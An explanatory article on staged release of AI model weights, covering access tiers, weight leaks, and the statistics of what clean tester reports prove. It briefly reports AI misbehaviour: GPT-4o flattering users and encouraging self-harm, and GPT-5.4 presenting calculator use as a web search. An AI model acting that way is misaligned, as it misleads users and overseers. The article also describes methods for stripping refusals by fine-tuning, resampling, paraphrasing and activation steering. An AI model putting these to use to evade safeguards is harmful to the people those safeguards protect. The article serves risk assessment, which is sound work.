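# Staged release to trusted testers before model weights are published

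## What staged release of model weights is

Staged release is the practice of widening access to an artificial intelligence model step by step, with a chance to stop before the developer publishes the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine its output for any input. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Early in a staged release, the only outsiders with access are trusted testers, people or organisations that the developer chooses to use the model before the public can. Some testers only chat with the model, while others train it further. The developer hopes to hear about bad behaviour while it can still withhold the weights.

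Releasing weights carries higher stakes as open models get stronger. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. DeepSeek has since published a framework that sets conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

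### Why publication is final

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) includes a letter in which the two US senators give an example. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son and begging for money, ChatGPT declined, but LLaMA, which Meta had built with few such restrictions, wrote it.

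Refusals come from training, so more training can remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but by Casper and colleagues' reading of the literature, the best defences last only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when someone other than the inventor attacks them. An attacker might still need only minutes and tens of dollars to break a defence that survived thousands of steps. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are weaker still, because they are separate programs that anyone running the model can leave out.

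A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to fix every copy of it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but that doesn't change the copies people already have.

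Once the weights are published, the developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see them. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

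Hardware requirements do limit who can use published weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether the weights are available) from access (whether a given person can use them). It calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about $200,000, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. That price keeps out casual users who want to own their machines, but it is much less of a barrier to anyone who can rent them, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

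### The forms of access, from internal use to public weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a gradient of several arrangements between secrecy and publication. Under purely internal use, only the developer's staff have access to the model. They can do anything to it and the developer gives up nothing, but Solaiman argues that understanding a system's effects takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has.

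The most limited form of outside access is a hosted chat for a few people. Testers use a web page or messaging service for chat testing, which means conversing with the model and reporting what it does, without a fixed protocol. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can read the conversations, change the model overnight, or close the accounts.

An API (application programming interface) lets a tester's own software send requests to the model. The tester can then run thousands of prompts and score the replies automatically. The developer can still log the traffic, limit its rate and revoke access.

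Hosted fine-tuning lets testers change the model as well as question it. They supply training examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own servers. Testers can use this for adversarial fine-tuning, in which they try to remove the model's safeguards or draw out the most dangerous ability it can reach. Blocking harmful training data prevents misuse during the test. But Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights will typically not want to restrict the data, because the purpose is to see what people would do without restrictions. One compromise would be to leave the data unrestricted only for vetted testers, though the developer would then learn less about what everyone else would do.

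A gated download puts the weights on the tester's own machine after some form of application. The tester can examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it by any method and run it offline. The developer keeps a licence agreement and a list of testers' names. Some developers barely screen applicants. For example, users had to provide contact details and accept the terms on the download page for Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Once weights are public, everyone can do what a gated tester can, and the developer no longer has a list of who has them.

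The developer's control drops steeply between hosted fine-tuning and the gated download. Through the hosted fine-tuning stage, a developer who dislikes what the testers find can end the test, but once testers have downloaded the weights, ending it depends on every recipient deleting the files.

Shortly after publishing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the AI company Thinking Machines arranged most of these forms into a sequence in its 2026 post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A release can start with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored access for the general public, and eventually reach open weights, which anyone can download. Hosted fine-tuning, which the company sells through a service named Tinker, comes between ordinary API use and publication. Thinking Machines also wants vetted safety researchers to have "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's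 internals, along the way.

Thinking Machines proposes to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model might stay at an intermediate stage for good. The post does not say what evidence should justify the next step or halt progress, though the company promises a fuller framework with stop conditions. Without conditions fixed in advance, a stage can easily become just a delay before release, because a developer under commercial pressure may read almost any result as a reason to continue.

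### How the term changed its meaning

OpenAI brought the phrase into use in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared might help people write phishing emails. The company published four versions, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters (another word for weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. The intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

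Every stage of that release was itself irreversible, because anyone could download the smaller model. What people did with it served as evidence about a larger model that only OpenAI and a few research partners could use. That evidence is weak when the larger model has new abilities, since people cannot misuse an ability that the smaller model lacks. OpenAI could still decide not to publish the largest version. When it released the third version, it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, could change its plan to publish the largest. It saw no significant misuse and went ahead.

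By then the delay was less useful, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020. It offered a single model through an API and planned to broaden access over time, saying that it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted a form of access it could adjust. Staged release is still understood this way. Casper and colleagues use "staged deployment" to mean gradually increasing access to a model before a full open release, for instance through a beta test with a small group. The audience and its permitted uses expand while the model stays much the same, so testers' findings apply directly to the weights that the developer may publish.

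Staged release now also covers models whose weights nobody plans to publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI was to begin with a small group of partners, and its chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model at any stage of such a rollout, but a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, so it has to learn what it needs from the earlier stages.

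### What early access is for

One reason to give outsiders early access is to find unexpected behaviour, since people who did not build a model will try things its builders never considered. How well this works depends on who the testers are, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises two problems with letting the developer choose them. The group may cover too narrow a range of uses, and testers may fear losing access if they share unflattering outputs. The paper proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access.

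A developer may also want to know what people will train the model to do and what it can do afterwards. OpenAI argued in 2024 that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Testers cannot assess this through a chat interface, because it only gives them access to the unmodified model.

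Early access can also serve a different aim, which is to give defenders time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could prepare their defences before the public had it. Thinking Machines compares this to the computer security custom of telling a vendor about a flaw privately before announcing it. This kind of programme is meant to produce patched software, and it can succeed completely even if the developer learns little about how its model misbehaves.

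Early testers also provide practical feedback for developers and their customers. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it listed among its supporters companies that had given early feedback and were keen to build products with the model (Meta, 2023). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that the earliest testers of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, rated pictures, and that the company used these ratings to select training images for their beauty.

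Of these aims, only the search for unexpected behaviour and the study of adaptation mainly gather evidence about harm. A single programme can serve all the aims at once, so the number of early users means little unless we know what they were doing. Stability AI reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, an average of up to 170 each. Its announcement credits this testing with "numerous insights" but describes no organised search for harmful images.

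### Leaks

Those beta testers used the model through Discord, a messaging service, and held no copy of it. A separate group of researchers received the weights, after Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that researchers could apply for them. ActuIA puts the size of this group at about 1,000, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) puts it at just over 1,000. The public release followed on 22 August, as Willison (2022) confirms in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

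By then the weights were reportedly already on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates the incident to 17 August. Solaiman instead puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release. Counted from 10 August, that is 22 August, the day of the official publication, so the figure looks like the length of the whole research stage, unless the count starts from an earlier opening of the Discord test. If the database's date is right, the restriction on access was effective for a week at most.

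The leak probably did limited harm, because it came only a few days before a release that Stability AI had already promised, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the public weights as the researchers' version with a few extra training steps. But if a researcher had reported a problem on 18 August serious enough to cancel the release, cancelling would have achieved very little because the weights had already leaked.

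Meta lost more when LLaMA leaked, because it had not announced any stage of release to the public. In *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, Meta offered four sizes of the model under a noncommercial licence, with access granted case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets users copy a file from one another, so there is no central copy to take down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but it defended its approach and sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

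It is unclear how many people held LLaMA legitimately. The senators asked Meta this in June 2023. The following month, Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access, but that count covers a period that ran well past the leak and doesn't show how many requests Meta had approved in the first week.

One likely reason such gates fail is that small risks add up across many recipients. If each of 1,000 recipients has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on a copy, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Each additional tester who downloads the weights might notice a fault, but might also leak them. Hosted testers do not add to that risk in the same way, because a developer can recruit 10,000 of them without handing out any copies. However, they cannot freely inspect the model's internals or alter it.

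Researchers are looking for ways to avoid this trade-off. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model so that some of its layers never leave the developer's servers, locking it to particular secure hardware, and distributing it encrypted. Splitting slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many developers could not afford. The encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 had in 2019.

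## What it proves when a small group of testers reports no problem

Suppose a developer gives ten trusted testers hosted access to a model. Each tester holds 50 chats, and nobody reports a problem. This doesn't show that the model is safe to publish, because a model that fails once in every few thousand chats would usually pass the same test. We can use simple probability to work out which failure rates the result rules out.

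### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that a chat contains something the developer counts as a failure, such as a racist insult. Assume that $p$ is the same for every chat and that the chats are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Then one chat has no failures with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ chats have none with probability $(1-p)^n$.

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with what the testers observed. To find it, we set the chance of a completely clean test to 5% and solve for $p$:

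$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If testers see no failures in 500 chats, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 0.6%. If the model failed more often than that, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure.

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole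 operations. They recommend it for samples above 30.

The bound is reassuring about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones:

| True failure rate | Chance of appearing in 500 chats | Chats needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected failures in a million public chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 100 |
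| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 300,000 | 10 |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 chats had about a 5% chance of showing up in our test, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million public chats. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the ten testers would need to hold 3,000 chats each, or 600 a day for a five-day week. They are unlikely to have the time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, and that two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

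Failures this rare matter in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved with ordinary ChatGPT users, using another model to label the replies. That model labeled 39 of every 100,000 replies as containing disallowed hate content and 4.6 as containing disallowed extremist content. At those rates, a random sample of 500 replies would have about an 18% chance of including any of the hate content and a 2% chance of including any of the extremist content.

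### Chats by the same tester resemble each other

The calculation so far treats the 500 chats as independent, but they came from ten people, and each person's chats tend to be alike. A tester who asks polite cooking questions in English will probably do so many times. If the model turns abusive only when a user insults it in Tagalog, that tester will miss the failure in all 50 chats for the same reason.

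Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-class correlation, $\rho$. It is the share of the total variation that lies between testers, as opposed to between one tester's own chats. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which goes back to work by Kish in 1965. If each tester holds $m$ chats, we divide the total by a "design effect":

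$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho = 0$, our 500 chats still count as 500 observations. If $\rho = 1$, all of a tester's chats turn out the same way. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, each tester's cluster of chats then counts as one observation, so our 500 chats would count as only ten.

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$. The 500 chats are then equivalent to about 85 independent chats, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%.

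Correlations of this size and larger occur in language-model data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models mention individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated answers to one prompt should be more alike than one person's different chats, so this figure is only a rough guide to the correlation a developer should assume among a tester's chats.

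The 3.5% figure is approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of the design effect a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies smoothly from tester to tester. Under that model, the same correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 1.7%. But failures may be concentrated in a smaller group of users. Suppose 26% of users have the kind of chats where the model fails 13% of the time, and nobody else ever sees a failure. The correlation is again about 0.1, and the overall failure rate is 3.4%. Ten random testers would all come from the unaffected 74% about one time in twenty, which is the chance of error a 95% bound allows. A developer that doesn't know how failures cluster should therefore use 3.5%.

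For the same reason, recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people to chat more. If our ten testers held 500 chats each, their 5,000 chats would count as only 98 at the same correlation, and the bound would still be about 3%. Fifty testers holding ten chats each would lower it to about 1.1% with a tenth as many chats. This only helps if the new testers differ from the old ones. Forty more engineers from the same company might add very little, and the developer wouldn't learn much about teenagers from them, however many took part.

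Failures can also cluster by prompt, which makes published counts hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which on four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those prompts, about half of the sampled responses went wrong. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, but users experience the rate per response, and Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

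### Testers may not report what they see

A lack of reports from testers is weaker evidence than logs that show no failures. If testers report only half of the failures they meet, the chance that a chat leads to a report is $p/2$. The test then shows that $p/2$ is below 0.6%, so the bound on $p$ is 1.2%. If they report one failure in ten, the bound is 6%. If they report half and the correlation is 0.1, the bound is roughly 7%, more than ten times the original 0.6%.

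Testers may also stay silent for more ordinary reasons than fear of losing access. They may not recognise a false medical claim, or may assume that the developer already knows about a crude joke. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. For each side effect, *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* used only studies that explicitly reported on it, because the others might have had no cases or might not have reported them.

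A developer can do the same by asking testers to file a report after every session, even when they find no problem, and counting only the sessions with reports. If six of our ten testers filed these reports, $n$ would be 300 and the simple bound would be 1%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, that is much better evidence than if only 10% say so.

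When testers use a hosted model, the developer can directly estimate what share of failures they report. It can read a random sample of the logs, count the failures, and check how many the testers mentioned. It can't do this with testers who have downloaded the weights.

### When testers fine-tune the model

Testers who fine-tune a model produce variants, and the question becomes how likely it is that the next variant someone makes will be harmful. The variant is then the unit to count. If testers make 12 variants and all are harmless, the 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/12}$, or about 22%. (The rule of three gives 25%, a reminder that it is a poor approximation for small samples.)

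By running 10,000 prompts through each of the 12 variants, the developer would become more confident that those 12 are harmless but would learn very little about a thirteenth. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 harmless variants, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These figures also assume that testers choose their training data much as the public will, and the differences between variants can matter more than their number.

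### What the developer believed beforehand

A 95% upper bound of 0.6% means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.6% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.6% is not necessarily 95%. To calculate it, we need to estimate how likely such a rate was before the test and then apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that shows up once in 1,000 chats, and an 80% chance that it never fails. A flawed model gets through 500 chats without a failure with probability $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, while a flawless one always does. After a clean test, the probability that the model is flawed is

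$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.61}{0.2 \times 0.61 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.13$$

500 clean chats lower the developer's suspicion from 20% to 13%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 3,200. If the suspected flaw showed up only once in 10,000 chats, the same 500 would lower the suspicion only from 20% to 19%.

The obvious objection is that the developer made up the 20%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, accept that the starting belief has a large effect when a test finds nothing, and argue that it should therefore be chosen carefully. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray dye is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Someone who expected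 the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would be 95% sure that it was below 0.11% after seeing the results from the 167 patients.

Supposedly neutral starting beliefs don't avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues tried several that statisticians commonly use, and the upper bound on the risk, at 95% probability, ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

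For a language model, the natural starting point is the previous version's record. That record is useful for predicting familiar faults but, as with the smaller versions of GPT-2, less useful for predicting new abilities.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper bound as an estimate. A screening test for rare metabolic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negatives when it flagged a co-author's newborn daughter. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while using their best estimate gave 5.3%. The supposedly cautious upper bound made illness look less likely because it made a false alarm look more likely. A developer could make the same mistake when a toxicity classifier with no recorded errors raises its first alarm.

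### Attackers search for failures

Bounds of this kind don't cover attackers, because the calculations assume chats sampled from some population of ordinary use. An attacker keeps rewording a refused prompt until something works, so the risk depends on whether the attacker can find any prompt that produces a failure. Such a prompt can exist even when the failure rate averaged over everyone's chats is tiny. For example, a strange string of characters might break the model every time but add nothing to $p$ because no ordinary user types it.

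*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any tricks to get around refusals, and had an automated judge score the answers. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

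Rewording can have an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without telling it to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when a paraphrase asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

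Publishing the weights makes this kind of search easier. A script on the attacker's own machine can easily make the 30,000 attempts that were too many for our ten testers. Once a prompt works, the attacker can post it for everyone else to use.

A developer can ask testers to search for failures as attackers do, as in large red-teaming exercises, but if they find none, that doesn't give the developer a failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that elicit failures, so it doesn't estimate how likely those failures are under normal use. An unsuccessful search shows only that these testers found no failures in the time they had. There is no formula for predicting from that result whether a more skilful attacker with a year to search would find one.

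### One failure proves that the failure exists

Suppose instead that one of the 500 chats contains a racist insult. The developer now knows that the model can produce one, even though the testers were few, their chats were alike, and nine other people might have kept quiet. The developer only has to check that the report is genuine and that the output counts as a failure.

One failure in 500 independent chats is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Narrowing that range would take many more chats, ideally including repeats of the prompt that caused the failure.

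Small tests therefore provide much better grounds for stopping a release than for going ahead with it. A developer that fixes the fault can't rerun the same 500 chats and claim the 0.6% bound for the new version, because it adjusted the model after seeing those chats and they are no longer a fresh sample.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses very little of the information in a clean test, since it records each chat only as a success or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model would produce the bad behaviour if sent the same query again. Two queries may both meet with refusals when one has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance. Estimating these chances lets testers treat the second query as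 a warning before anything has gone wrong.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to shrink as a power of $n$, so they plot the ten highest elicitation probabilities from a small test on suitable logarithmic scales, fit a line to them, and extend it.

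As an invented example, suppose the top query in 100 succeeds with probability $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent is −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst query would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

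The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

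A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision that a developer can't reverse, but a clean test alone gives no forecast. More seriously, the method assumes that the public will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and that attackers won't adapt to the model. Most of the experiments also measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute, and so missed every other way of giving the same instructions.

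Angell and colleagues remove that last restriction with importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, then sample answers from the copy, where harmful ones are common. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the developer or a gated tester can use it before publication, but someone in a hosted chat cannot.

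Eshra and colleagues avoid this requirement by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten gets a somewhat bad answer, one in ten of those gets a worse one, and so on for four steps, the last event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but each step only requires estimating a one-in-ten chance. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the weights. However, they measured overlong and repetitive answers, not toxicity, and used artificially generated prompts, so their probabilities are useful for comparing models but not for predicting what the public will see.

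The most direct forecasts come from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those seen after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well overall, but the simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

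Even tests at this scale can miss rare failures. If an audit of about 700,000 replies found no failures, the rule of three would suggest an upper bound of roughly 1 in 230,000 on the failure rate. Williams and colleagues claim only to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least once in 35,000 replies, because they assume that their audit needs ten examples to notice a pattern and allow for up to ten unknown patterns at once. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Simple sampling is impractical for even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, which would take three billion samples without a failure to rule out by the rule of three.

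A developer that has only ever published weights has no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent logs. That is accurate enough to be useful to such a developer, but the conversations are with hosted models that users could not alter.

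## What developers have published about their early-access programmes

To judge what a test with no reported problems rules out, a reader needs to know how many people took part, what they could do with the model, how long they had and whether they would have reported a failure. Developers seldom publish all of this. Their accounts resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor chooses one patient to describe. Such a report can show that something happened, but not how often it happens.

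### GPT-2's four research partners

When OpenAI published the third of GPT-2's four versions in August 2019, it announced that four research organisations were studying both that version and the full model, which was still private. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. The University of Texas at Austin was testing how well software detects text from fine-tuned GPT-2 models, and the University of Oregon was developing probes for bias. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was exploring how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model.

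The full model came out in November, so the partners had at least two months before publication. Some had longer, because OpenAI's August report already contained preliminary results. The announcement gave the number of organisations but not the number of individual researchers.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, as a hostile downloader might, on four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and got models that could write propaganda for each. Chatting with the unaltered model would not have revealed how readily it could be adapted to an ideology. A few successes were enough to show that this misuse was possible, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Automated detectors had low accuracy on the models' output, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

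In an early experiment by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate a propagandist who discards the model's worst attempts, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes a later Cornell survey with 200 respondents for each version of the model. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

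OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to publish the full model because its average rating was only 0.19 points higher than that of the next-largest version. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The survey was rather small to support this argument. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two groups of 200 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The true difference could then have been nearly 0.6 points, close to the 0.65 that separated the two smaller versions.

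How much a new model appears to add also depends on the baseline. The full model added little to the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, but it was 0.84 points more credible than the version published in May. A developer that releases a series of slightly stronger models can judge each increase to be small without ever having to justify the total increase.

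OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat, and it had no way to monitor people who had downloaded the smaller versions.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low to rely on the detector alone. It published the weights anyway, partly to help others study detection. It also reasoned that a motivated group could build a similar model without its help, which was plausible because several groups already had.

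OpenAI had not said in August which findings would change its plan, so it could note Middlebury's result as a risk without treating it as a reason to stop.

The programme produced less evidence about toxicity. None of the four partners was responsible for measuring how often ordinary users would encounter abusive text. OpenAI itself ran the probes for gender, racial and religious bias that it described in November, and it said they were not comprehensive.

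### Anonymous previews on Chatbot Arena

Four partners can study a model in depth, but they cover few of the ways people will use it. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, lets many more people test a model, though in much less depth. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Willison (2024) quotes a policy of LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, that let developers enter unreleased models anonymously. LMSYS counted a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public API or service offered it. A developer planning to publish a model's weights could therefore have many strangers try the model first without giving them the weights.

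This arrangement removes some of the pressures that trusted testers face. The developer doesn't choose the voters, who have no special access to lose and don't know whose model they are criticising when they vote.

A vote records which reply someone preferred but not why, so votes are a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose a model normally wins half its votes, but insults the user in one chat in 1,000 and loses the vote each time. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%. After 3,000 votes, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 1.8 percentage points, roughly 36 times the size of the drop. Those 3,000 chats would have a 95% chance of containing at least one insult, but the developer would have to read them to find it.

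Votes can also reward harmful responses. Someone who asks for a cruel joke about an ethnic group may well vote for the model that writes one over the model that declines.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used private testing on Chatbot Arena, with data on two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. A few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, tested many private variants and could choose which scores to make public. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4, an open-weight model. The site did not require developers to publish every model they tested, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

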